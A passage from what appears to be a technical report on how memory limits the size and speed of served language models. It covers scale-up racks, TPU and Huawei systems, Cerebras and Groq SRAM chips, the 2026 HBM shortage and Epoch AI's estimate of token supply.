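| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2 H100 servers |
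| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2 H100 servers |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion | 2 GB200 racks |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion | 1 GB300 or 2 GB200 racks |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 30 trillion | 83 trillion | 4 Rubin racks |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 240 trillion | 442 trillion | 4 Rubin Ultra racks |

On these numbers, scale-up memory severely limited models in 2024 but stopped doing so once racks became available, although companies needed until 2026 to install enough racks to serve their largest user bases. The jump to 240 trillion comes largely from assuming that developers will move from eight total parameters per active parameter to thirty, and partly from Nesov's expectation that they will use larger models to make up for a shortage of new training text.

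The cap applies to reinforcement learning as well as to serving users, because most of the work in reinforcement learning is inference. In this stage of training, the model writes long answers to problems, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from existing text, can be spread across racks with little loss of speed. NVIDIA reports that going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs kept 98.5% of the speed per GPU when pretraining a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. A company could therefore pretrain a model too large to refine or serve efficiently. Nesov's *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* attributes the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to this limit, saying that they gained less from reinforcement learning than smaller models did.

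This argument depends heavily on the speed target. If users accept 40 tokens per second, six H100 servers can form a pipeline under the same formula, which raises the 2024 cap to about 3.8 trillion parameters, close to the best size for that year's compute. Even slower service might be fine for an agent that works overnight.

### The DeepSeek objection

DeepSeek planned to serve V3 on groups of 320 GPUs, spread over 40 ordinary servers with 25.6 TB of GPU memory in total. LMSYS did much the same with 12 H100 servers. If operators can combine the memory of many servers through network cards, the memory of one server or rack does not seem to limit model size.

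Nesov accepts that V3 is an exception to his rule, which assumes that experts exchange data only within a scale-up domain. He calls his limits soft upper bounds, but doubts that the largest models could do the same as V3, since the exchanges must cross the slow network twice in every layer. Lockwood writes in *Expert parallelism* that DeepSeek never spread the experts for one token across more than four servers, because the links between servers were the limiting factor.

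Zhao and colleagues calculated that, with 32 users per GPU, the network limited V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user. The list of numbers sent between GPUs for each token grows at most with the square root of the number of active parameters. Nesov's 2026 model has 1.3 trillion active parameters, 35 times as many as V3, so its lists could be six times as long, which would lower the limit to about 11 tokens per second. Serving fewer users per GPU would raise both speed and cost.

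Kimi K3 avoids part of this by compressing its lists, but it is still limited to 49 tokens per second over ordinary cards. DeepSeek's users got about a quarter of Nesov's target. The V3 case therefore shows that a company can serve a large model cheaply without racks if its users accept slow answers, but not that the same company could have done so at 80 tokens per second.

### What is known about closed models

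OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their flagship models, so the argument can only be tested on them using outsiders' estimates. GPT-4 is reported, without confirmation, to have 1.8 trillion parameters, more than the 1.3 trillion Nesov allows for 2023. He says this is because long reasoning and reinforcement learning mattered little at the time.

Then models got smaller. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) assumes that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, to fit on one server of eight H100s because this avoided the expense of serving a single prompt over a slower network. Nesov describes the same mechanism. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* instead attributes the change to demand for inference, which exceeded providers' expectations after ChatGPT and GPT-4. A company that spends most of its money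 on inference does better to train a smaller model on more text. Llama 3 70B, for example, has as many parameters as Llama 2 70B but took far more training compute. This explanation doesn't depend on a memory limit. It predicts that models will grow when inference gets cheaper or customers will pay more, whereas Nesov's predicts growth when domains get bigger. Racks both enlarge domains and make inference cheaper, so the arrival of larger models in 2026 is consistent with both explanations.

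GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 before it had many racks, is the most useful case. Lockwood considers a very large OpenAI model, apparently this one, that cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o. If the profit margins were equal, the larger model needed 15 times as many GPUs, or 120 H100s with 9.6 TB of memory. Nesov estimates about 7 trillion parameters from an assumed training run on 100,000 H100s. Both estimates imply that the model was far too big for one server. By Nesov's formula, it would have needed a pipeline of five B200 servers and run at 44 tokens per second at most. He concedes that if it ran faster, it was probably smaller.

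OpenAI's later decisions fit the argument less well. Once it had GB200 racks, OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 a full course of reinforcement learning and sold it more cheaply. It did not, and Nesov has no explanation. OpenAI may have had better uses for the compute by then, but that would mean memory was not the main obstacle.

For 2026, Nesov estimates about 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active parameters. He thinks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is probably a model of this class and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may be. He derives the size from the formula above and guesses about data-centre power, without measuring either model. Li, chief scientist of an AI start-up, tested how many obscure facts each model had memorised, since a larger model can store more of them, and estimated 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. However, later checks found that the scoring had inflated small models'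 scores and that about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems made the estimates for the largest models much smaller.

A model's size can't be determined from its price. Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens. If it has 1.3 trillion active parameters, reading a million tokens takes 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or about 11 minutes on one GB200 GPU running at 40% of its peak 4-bit speed. At SemiAnalysis's $2.21 per GPU-hour, that is about 40 cents. The price is so far above this cost that it is consistent with a model several times larger or smaller, which also weakens Lockwood's inference from the price of GPT-4.5.

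Whether racks limit the size of today's flagships depends on their ratio of total to active parameters, which nobody outside the companies knows. Nesov assumes eight total parameters per active one, but V3 has 18, K3 has 27 and V4-Pro has 33. At a ratio of 30, he expects the best model size to be the one that gets 240 training tokens per active parameter. For the 2026 training budget, that gives 950 billion active and about 28 trillion total parameters, slightly above what GB200 racks can serve at 80 tokens per second and well above the limit for a GB300 rack. In an earlier post, he expected models of tens of trillions of parameters, which most of the installed hardware could not serve efficiently. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI's models are sparser than Anthropic's, with more total parameters per active one, and that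 this pulls the two companies towards different hardware. If he is right, OpenAI would reach the memory limit sooner than Anthropic with the same training compute.

### TPU pods, Huawei's supernodes and Rubin

Google and Huawei also make large scale-up domains. Google links its TPU chips into pods, and Huawei sells supernodes such as the CloudMatrix384, which has 384 Ascend 910C chips. The table applies Nesov's formula to each machine using the manufacturers' specifications. For Rubin, it uses the lower bandwidth that NVIDIA specified in September 2026.

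| Domain | Chips | Memory | Time to read it | Domains in pipeline | Largest 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack | 72 | 13.4 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| TPUv7 pod | 256 | 49 TB | 26 ms | 1 | 49 trillion |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 49 TB | 40 ms | 1, at 75 tokens/s | 49 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 72 | 20.7 TB | 15 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
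| AMD MI455X rack | 72 | 31 TB | 18.5 ms | 3 | 93 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra rack (planned) | 144 | 110 TB | 12–13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |

A Rubin rack has barely more memory than a GB300 rack but reads it more than twice as fast, so a model can be spread over four racks without becoming too slow. Four racks take exactly the permitted 37.5 milliseconds, so if NVIDIA lowered the bandwidth any further, the pipeline would shrink to three racks and the limit on model size would fall to 62 trillion parameters.

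TPUs gave some companies a head start in memory. According to *Musings on reported cost of compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), OpenAI relied mostly on eight-chip NVIDIA servers with 0.64–1.44 TB each at the time. Anthropic had racks of Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra chips with 6 TB per rack, and was expected to get about a gigawatt of TPUs in 2026. If memory per domain sets feasible model size, Anthropic could have offered models several times larger than OpenAI's throughout 2025.

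The comparison of TPUs with NVIDIA's racks rests mainly on specifications. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* calls the two "neck and neck" as AI systems, but as of August 2026 InferenceX had not published results for TPUv7. Which models a TPU pod can run well also depends on more than memory. Patel says that DeepSeek shaped its experts for NVIDIA's H100 generation and that TPUs struggle with them. A likely reason is that each TPU connects directly only to its neighbours, so messages between distant chips must pass through others, while NVIDIA's switches connect all 72 GPUs equally.

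Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. One Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory, less than a B200, and reads it at 3.2 TB/s, well under half the B200's speed. A full CloudMatrix384 would therefore just miss Nesov's target, although it has 3.7 times as much memory as a GB200 rack. Huawei's engineers measured 1,943 output tokens per second per chip on DeepSeek-R1 with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token for each user, and 538 with a limit of 15 milliseconds. A Chinese company with such machines could serve models far larger than any it has released, including K3. The supply of chips and the compute for training therefore probably hold Chinese models back more than domain size does.

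The figures for Rubin Ultra are the least certain. NVIDIA plans to put 144 of these GPUs in a new rack called Kyber, and Nesov expects enough of them for the largest services in 2028. A commenter on his post cites a SemiAnalysis report that Kyber will be late and won't ship with Rubin Ultra, which would postpone the 442-trillion-parameter cap. By Nesov's numbers, a delay would affect only models with more than 83 trillion parameters, the most that ordinary Rubin racks can serve.

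## Cerebras and Groq: fast chips with little memory

A 72-GPU rack lets an operator serve thousands of people, but it does little to speed up the answer to one person. Two American companies, Cerebras and Groq, designed chips to make individual answers faster. These chips keep the model's weights in SRAM, the memory built into the processor chip. An SRAM cell normally uses six transistors to store one bit, while the DRAM in an HBM stack uses one transistor and a capacitor. A processor can therefore read SRAM much faster, but each byte takes up far more silicon.

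### What a wafer and a chip can hold

Chipmakers normally print many chips on a silicon wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and sells it as a single processor, with spare circuits to make up for defects. According to *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, the current wafer has 56 times the area of NVIDIA's largest GPU. Half of the wafer's area is SRAM, but it holds only 44 GB. Newer manufacturing processes won't add much memory, because SRAM cells stopped shrinking between the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre generations.

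Groq instead links hundreds of ordinary-sized chips. NVIDIA paid $20 billion for Groq's technology and staff at the end of 2025, and the resulting chip, Groq 3, is now an NVIDIA product. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) lists 512 MB of SRAM per chip and 256 chips in a rack, or 128 GB per rack.

The table compares both chips with a Rubin GPU, using NVIDIA's lowered bandwidth figure from September 2026. The lower rows are for a model with one trillion parameters at 4-bit precision, whose weights take 500 GB. The last row assumes the model's cache is as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, which takes 9 GB for 128,000 tokens.

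| | Cerebras wafer | Groq 3 chip | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 44 GB | 0.5 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth | 21,000 TB/s | 150 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Time to read all of it | 2 microseconds | 3.4 microseconds | 15,000 microseconds |
| Needed for the weights | 12 wafers | 1,024 chips (4 racks) | 2 GPUs |
| Left for KV cache | 28 GB | 12 GB | 76 GB |
| Conversations of 128,000 tokens | 3 | 1 | 8 |

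If the files were 11% larger than the simple sum, as Kimi K3's are, the weights would need 13 wafers or five Groq racks. The current Groq chip doesn't support NVIDIA's 4-bit number format, which the company plans to add in a successor. If the weights have to be stored at 8-bit, they fill eight racks.

SRAM chips need few simultaneous users to stay busy. A Groq 3 chip can do about eight 8-bit operations for every byte it reads, so four users are enough to occupy its arithmetic units when it runs a dense model, compared with about 456 for a Rubin GPU.

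### Kimi K3 on wafers

Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights fit on eight B300 GPUs but would fill 36 Cerebras wafers, with no room for anything else. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) describes how Cerebras runs K3 at 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second, assuming 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and an average request of 256,000 tokens. The weights stay in place, and only intermediate results move from wafer to wafer, as in pipeline parallelism.

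SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026), a page of AI-written summaries of Chieng's post, gives the number as 59 wafers. The source is weak, but the number fits K3's structure. Each layer's weights take about 17 GB. If Cerebras puts two delta-attention layers on each wafer, the 69 delta-attention layers need 35 wafers. Giving each of the 24 latent-attention layers its own wafer brings the total to 59.

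In that layout, a wafer with a latent-attention layer has about 27 GB free for caches. A 256,000-token request needs 147 MB of that, so at most about 180 requests fit at once. A GB300 rack with the same 8-bit cache has room for about 4,600. *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips* (Owen, 2026) quotes Cerebras as saying that on-chip memory "sets the ceiling on concurrent requests", and advises readers to judge Cerebras's speeds together with the number of users served.

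虎嗅网 argues that Cerebras loses much of its speed when a model spans several wafers, because each wafer can exchange only 150 GB/s with the outside, less than a sixth of what one NVIDIA GPU can. This seems overstated for a pipeline with one user. K3 would send 7,168 numbers per token from one wafer to the next, about 14 KB at 16-bit, which takes a tenth of a microsecond. SnipVote gives two microseconds for each hop between wafers, so 59 wafers would add about 0.12 milliseconds per token, about a quarter of the 0.5 milliseconds each token takes at 2,000 tokens per second. The narrow link would matter much more if Cerebras split single layers across wafers, since K3's experts would then have to exchange data over it at every layer.

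### Why GPUs fall short of their bandwidth for one user

GPUs should be able to serve a single user much faster than they do. SemiAnalysis calculates the limit for GLM-5 on its InferenceX benchmark. At 4-bit precision, each token requires reading about 21 GB of active weights. Eight B200s can together read 64 TB/s, which allows 3,047 tokens per second without speculative decoding. Ordinary serving software reached only about 8% of that.

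SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to latency. At 3,047 tokens per second, the whole model has to run in 0.33 milliseconds for each token. In a model with 80 layers, that leaves about 4 microseconds per layer. But Erdil estimated that, for Llama 3 70B, eight GPUs take 13 microseconds to exchange data once and launch the next calculation, and they have to do this at least twice per layer.

Ordinary GPU software launches a series of small routines, or kernels, and each takes time to set up. The GPU clears its on-chip memory between kernels, so each kernel writes its unfinished results to HBM and the next one reads them back. HBM takes about 100 nanoseconds to return the first byte, and SemiAnalysis says this delay has not improved at all, while bandwidth has grown two to three times with each generation. These fixed delays take up most of each step when there is only one user, but barely matter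 when hundreds of users share them.

TileRT reached 494 tokens per second on the same eight GPUs with a single long-running kernel, which shows how much of the delay is due to software. It passes results along inside the chip, overlaps calculation with communication, and gives the GPUs different jobs. In one version of GLM, for example, one GPU decides which earlier tokens matter while the other seven compute attention. At 8-bit, the weights read per token double, which halves the bandwidth limit to about 1,500 tokens per second. TileRT reaches about a third of that limit.

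However, engineers must rebuild the program for every new architecture. TileRT's public version supports only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Groq and Cerebras face a similar problem because their compilers also plan the work in advance.

Software can approach the bandwidth limit but not raise it. Without speculative decoding, Llama 3 70B at 16-bit cannot exceed 457 tokens per second on eight B200s. Four Cerebras wafers could hold the model and read all of it in about seven microseconds, even if they read their parts one after another. Memory bandwidth would allow about 150,000 tokens per second, so other delays set the actual speed.

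### Who uses them in 2026

| Model | Hardware | Tokens/s for one user | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | up to 750 | Cerebras |
| Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion parameters) | Cerebras | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | Cerebras | 1,000 to over 2,000 | Cerebras |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 with Rubin GPUs | 3,400 | Artificial Analysis, cited by NVIDIA |
| GLM-5 (744 billion) | eight B200 GPUs with TileRT | 494 | SemiAnalysis |

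OpenAI is Cerebras's most important customer. According to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, the filing for Cerebras's 2026 stock-market listing discloses an agreement with OpenAI worth over $20 billion for 750 megawatts of inference capacity. Cerebras's total revenue in 2025 was $510 million. OpenAI first used the wafers for its coding model Codex-Spark, which AI Central's *Cerebras* puts at 1,000 tokens per second. In August 2026 it offered GPT-5.6 Sol in an "Ultrafast" mode to selected API customers. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, claims that this is five times as fast as the fast mode of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Sol's size is not public, so its speed is weak evidence of how well wafers handle very large models.

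Kimi K2.6 is better evidence. VentureBeat calls it the first open-weight model with a trillion parameters that Cerebras has served in production. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's Ukrainian report *Cerebras запустила трильйонну AI-модель Kimi K2.6 із частотою 1000 токенів на секунду*, Cerebras stores the weights at 4-bit, calculates at 16-bit and spreads the model over several wafers. The model ran 6.7 times as fast on Cerebras as on the fastest GPU cloud. A request with 10,000 input tokens took 5.6 seconds, including hidden reasoning and a 500-token answer, compared with 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service (Cerebras). Activant, an investment firm, notes that Artificial Analysis measured the speed through a private endpoint, which may not have carried normal traffic.

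NVIDIA sells the Groq rack to work alongside its Rubin GPUs, which do the prefill while the Groq chips do the decode. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*, reports that full production started in August and that the cloud company Nebius expects to have its first systems running later in the year. The 3,400 tokens per second in the table came from a test with 100,000 tokens of context, according to *NVIDIA запустила в полное производство Groq 3 LPX для ИИ-агентов* on the Russian site The Geek. Gemma's 31 billion parameters take up 31 GB at 8-bit, a quarter of one rack's memory. The test therefore doesn't show how fast a trillion-parameter model would run, since that needs at least four racks. For models of that size, NVIDIA claims 35 times the throughput per megawatt of a Blackwell rack and gives a target price of $45 per million tokens, three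 times what Moonshot charges for K3's output.

Cerebras is moving towards the same division of labour. According to the blog Rick-Brick (2026), Amazon's cloud service announced in March 2026 that it would combine Cerebras wafers with other chips in a split system. AMD also plans to pair its racks with Cerebras wafers. Cerebras's new CS-4 system runs the same wafer as before at twice the clock speed. SemiAnalysis says the CS-4 doubles the speed per user at about the same cost, and that its new network module will let operators connect it to machines with HBM to ease its shortage of memory.

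Some customers will pay a lot for speed. Activant's *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026) reports that 80% of SemiAnalysis's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, went to a fast mode at six times the normal price. SemiAnalysis's programmers stayed with an older model because the newer one had no fast mode. This is only one firm, and its programmers probably value speed more than most.

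SemiAnalysis still doubts that most operators need special chips. The companies behind MiMo and GLM run TileRT on GPUs they already owned to offer a premium fast service. An operator can switch GPUs between prefill, ordinary decode and fast decode within hours, while the share of dedicated chips is fixed at purchase. But TileRT handles only one request per server at a time, so it cannot replace a Cerebras system that has to answer many people quickly.

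虎嗅网 sees Cerebras's market value as a bet on distillation, the training of small models to imitate large ones. It argues that the 44 GB on one wafer will be enough for most uses if a 120-billion-parameter model can match today's trillion-parameter models within a year. But 120 billion parameters take 60 GB at 4-bit, so that model needs two wafers for its weights alone, and conversations take more memory. Distillation would help mainly by letting the same number of wafers serve more people.

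### Other ways around HBM

In their January 2026 paper, Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient, noting that both Cerebras and Groq later had to add external DRAM. They propose four directions for research:

| Direction | Capacity | Bandwidth | Hardware so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth flash | about 10 times HBM | similar to HBM, for reading | in development at SanDisk and SK Hynix |
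| Processing near memory | unchanged | 2–5 times standard memory, per watt | Marvell's Structera |
| 3D stacking of memory and logic | depends on the design | same as HBM, or higher with a custom design | AMD designs; Cerebras plans one |
| Low-latency links | unchanged | may fall slightly | changes to networks and chips |

High-bandwidth flash stacks flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, the way HBM stacks DRAM. One stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for the HBM4 stack that Ma and Patterson cite, and both would read about 1.6 TB/s. Four flash stacks could hold Kimi K3. But reading a full flash stack takes 0.31 seconds, so if a model used all of it for every token, a user would get about three tokens per second. Flash is therefore better suited to data that the GPU reads only occasionally, such as rarely used experts or a large body of reference text.

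Flash is also slow to respond, taking about 4 microseconds to deliver the first data, 40 times as long as HBM, according to Wang and colleagues. Their proposed design, FlashAccel, compensates for this by fetching weights into SRAM buffers before the GPU needs them, which is possible because a model uses its layers in a known order. They report that six flash stacks would raise throughput per GPU 2.5-fold if each token can take up to 100 milliseconds, or ten tokens per second for each user.

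The two papers reach different conclusions about keeping the KV cache in flash. Ma and Patterson rule it out because flash wears out with rewriting and the cache changes with every token. Wang and colleagues calculate from DeepSeek's published traffic that each decode GPU would write 27 TB of cache a day. A terabyte of the most durable flash can take about 55 TB of writes a day for five years, so it would last more than five years at that rate. This result depends on DeepSeek's compact cache. A model that stores as much per token as Llama 3.1 405B would write about 200 TB a day and wear out the same flash in under a year and a half.

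Processing near memory puts small processors on separate chips close to the memory, so data travels a shorter distance. Processing in memory builds the processors into the memory chips themselves and offers 5–10 times the bandwidth per watt. Samsung, SK Hynix and UPMEM have made versions of it, but software must split the model into pieces of 32–64 MB that rarely need to communicate, which is hard to do with a language model. Ma and Patterson prefer processing near memory, which allows pieces of 16–32 GB. Patel and Singh call processing in memory the most promising near-term answer to the memory wall, though they expect it to supplement GPUs, not replace them.

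3D stacking puts memory on top of a processor, or the reverse, with thousands of vertical connections between them. The simplest version places processors in the base layer of an HBM stack, which keeps HBM's bandwidth but uses a half to a third of the power. Custom designs with denser connections would be faster. Heat is the main difficulty because a stack has less surface to cool, but decode needs little arithmetic, so the processor can run slowly and produce less heat.

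Cerebras's wafers have bandwidth to spare but too little memory, a shortage that stacking DRAM on the wafer would solve. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company plans to do this in its CS-6, two generations away.

Faster links would reduce the delays that limit how quickly GPUs can serve a single user. Ma and Patterson suggest using networks with fewer hops between chips, having switches add up partial results on the way, and writing small incoming messages straight into SRAM. They also suggest that a chip could use an earlier or made-up value instead of waiting for a late message, if the quality of the answers doesn't suffer.

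## The memory shortage of 2026, and how many AI agents the supply can run

Until high-bandwidth flash or stacked designs reach the market, serving large models to many people requires HBM. In 2026, HBM makers cannot fill all their orders, which limits how many GPUs NVIDIA and its rivals can ship and therefore how many copies of a model can run at once.

### Why HBM output grows slowly

Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix has more than half of the market, according to Maruccia in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. All three also make ordinary DRAM for servers, PCs and phones, and a wafer used for one product can't be used for the other.

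HBM4 needs about three times the wafer capacity of conventional DRAM, according to a KB Securities estimate quoted by Kim in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*. This is partly because HBM chips use some of their area for the vertical connections that run through the stack and the circuits for their very wide interface, so a wafer holds fewer bits. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 97% chance of surviving assembly, only about 69% of the stacks work.

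AI companies already buy almost all HBM. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon bought more than 90% of it by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic chips. They can get more logic chips by outbidding phone makers. To get more HBM, they have to persuade memory makers to convert lines that now make ordinary DRAM, or wait for new plants.

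A new plant takes three to five years from ground-breaking to volume production, according to *記憶體短缺至2030年* from the Hong Kong news site HK01, which expects SK Hynix's large new sites to reach volume in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Another SK Hynix plant, costing $13 billion, will not open until 2030 (Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*). The company is spending at least $30 billion on capacity this year, up from about $23 billion in 2025, but spending on new buildings now will add little output before 2028.

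### How long the shortage could last

SK Hynix said in October that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that the company made an operating profit of $62 billion on quarterly revenue of $78 billion, a margin of about 80%. It has long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The company had reason to sound confident, because customers sign such contracts more readily when they expect a long shortage, and its shares had lost half their value since mid-year. But it also knows its orders better than outsiders do.

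Unnamed analysts estimate that supply will meet about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. Nikkei Asia published the estimate, and Maruccia repeats it alongside figures from the research firm Counterpoint, which expects output to grow 7.5% a year when closing the gap would take 12%. These numbers cannot describe the same market, because after two years of growth at 7.5% instead of 12%, supply would still meet about 92% of demand. The growth rates probably cover all memory, and the 60% only HBM. TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026) separately reports that the main suppliers can fill 60% of NVIDIA's needs for low-power DRAM, the slower memory beside its CPUs.

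By late November, forecasts for the wider memory market had diverged. Micron expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. BNP Paribas now expects supply and demand for DRAM and flash memory to come close to balance by mid-2027, a year earlier than it previously forecast, and the market research firm TrendForce thinks DRAM prices could level off in the second half of that year (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts*). HBM could stay scarce for longer than ordinary memory, but cheaper ordinary DRAM would help HBM buyers too, because it would make HBM the more profitable use of a wafer.

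### What the shortage does to prices

DIGITIMES reported in late 2025 that NVIDIA had agreed to pay SK Hynix in the mid-$500s for each HBM4 stack, over 50% more than for the previous generation. Forecasts of the 2027 price rose during 2026. In August, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) reported that analysts expected HBM prices in general to rise by more than 50%, and that the bank UBS estimated 79%. In October, Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, cited a Korea Economic Daily report that the price of HBM4 alone would rise by 121%, with a 36 GB stack going from $600 to about $1,300.

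Samsung and SK Hynix finished their 2027 HBM negotiations by the end of October but have not disclosed the price increase, according to 이, in *삼성·SK하이닉스, HBM 가격 협상력 확인…AMD "인상분 고객과 나눠 부담*. SK Hynix said that the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow considerably.

That gap explains why suppliers could ask for so much. Some prices for DDR5, the standard server and PC memory, nearly quadrupled in a year, while HBM prices stayed fixed in annual contracts. By August, HBM's profitability was about 40 percentage points lower than DDR5's. If a wafer yields a third as many bits when used for HBM, each gigabyte of HBM has to sell for three times the price of ordinary DRAM to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and stacking adds further cost.

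At $1,300 a stack, the 288 GB of memory on a Rubin GPU would cost $10,400 instead of $4,800. Spread over four years of continuous use, the extra $5,600 is about 16 cents per GPU-hour, compared with the total of $2.21 that SemiAnalysis assumed for a GB200 GPU. Running an agent would cost somewhat more, but the number of agents that can run depends much more on how many stacks exist.

Chip designers are absorbing part of the increase in memory prices for now. *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* (박, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts, and that the company expects its gross margin to fall from 74.9% to 71–72%. NVIDIA plans to charge more for new orders. According to TrendForce, it is also considering smaller memory stacks for Rubin Ultra. Using eight layers instead of twelve would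 cut the planned rack's memory from 110 TB to about 73 TB and reduce the size of the largest model it could serve.

KB Securities expects memory's share of spending on AI infrastructure to rise from 14% in 2025 to 40% in 2026 and 57% in 2027. TrendForce's estimate for 2027 is 68%. KB also expects the largest cloud companies to invest $1.3 trillion in 2027, which would put their memory spending at about $740 billion if the 57% share applied. SemiAnalysis estimates that all spending on AI accelerators that year, including their HBM, will be $627 billion. KB's share is possible only if much of the money goes to server DRAM and storage, so it is a poor guide to HBM spending. The KB analyst who made the forecast also argued that investors had undervalued Samsung and SK Hynix shares.

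### The case for a glut

Memory makers have often built too much during a boom and then watched prices collapse. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) names future overcapacity as a risk of the current boom, alongside the shortage. The new Korean plants will start producing in 2028, and demand that year already looks weaker than it did before. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of 2028 HBM demand by about 30% and its forecast of accelerator spending from $1.05 trillion to $758 billion. UBS estimates that about 30% of the data-centre capacity due in the United States in 2028 faces regulatory risk.

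Accelerator spending grows 21% in 2028 even in the lower forecast. SK Hynix says its DRAM and HBM output is effectively sold out through 2029, although this counts customers still negotiating. Both Korean companies say in their quarterly reports that contract volumes and delivery dates can change.

The contracts' strength depends on what a customer loses by cancelling. A customer that has paid 30% in advance gains by cancelling only if the market price has fallen by more than 30%. Goldman Sachs estimates that ordinary DRAM prices would have to be 32–51% below its forecast for Samsung's customers to gain by breaking their contracts, and 38–54% below for SK Hynix's. Most contracts would therefore survive a mild downturn, but a severe one could lead customers to cancel just as the new plants opened.

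A glut would hurt memory makers and help anyone who wants to run more agents. But a fall in orders can lead to a later shortage, because makers would postpone plants that take years to build.

### Epoch's estimate of a compute crunch

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the tokens that existing chips could generate with the tokens people want. Its supply estimate uses the 27,000 GB200 racks (1.9 million GPUs) and 21,000 GB300 racks (1.5 million GPUs) that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025. Together, these racks made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

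All of these racks run Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model with 32 billion active parameters, with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. Each request produces 1,000 tokens. Prompts are 8,000 tokens long for ordinary use and either 25,000 or 128,000 for coding agents. Every user must get at least 35 tokens per second.

For the shortest prompt on a GB200 rack, the calculation goes as follows:

- **Prefill** takes two operations per active parameter for each of the 8,000 tokens, or 512 trillion operations. The rack does 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, so this takes 0.7 milliseconds per user. Attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond. Reading the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds once for everybody, so arithmetic is the limit.
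- **Decode** takes 1,000 steps. Each step reads 500 GB of weights once and about 0.28 GB of cache per user, at 576 TB/s. The whole answer takes 868 milliseconds plus about 0.5 milliseconds per user, and memory bandwidth is the limit. The arithmetic takes about another 0.5 milliseconds per user.

Serving software can overlap the two stages by using the arithmetic units that are idle during decode to read the next prompts. The time for a batch is then the larger of the total arithmetic time and the total reading time:

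time in milliseconds = the larger of (1.5 × users) and (869 + 0.5 × users)

The two are equal at 869 users. A batch of that size takes 1.3 seconds and produces 869,000 tokens, about 667,000 per second. More users would not raise this rate, because the arithmetic units are already fully used. Epoch AI estimates 610,000 to 640,000 tokens per second after allowing for attention calculations that cannot overlap.

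Real machines are slower. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture, measured in SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. In the best fit, GPUs reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack to 400,000 tokens per second. That figure is an extrapolation, because the largest runs used far fewer GPUs than a full rack.

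| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Output from all 3.4 million GPUs, tokens/s | Output per GPU, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | about 5,900 |
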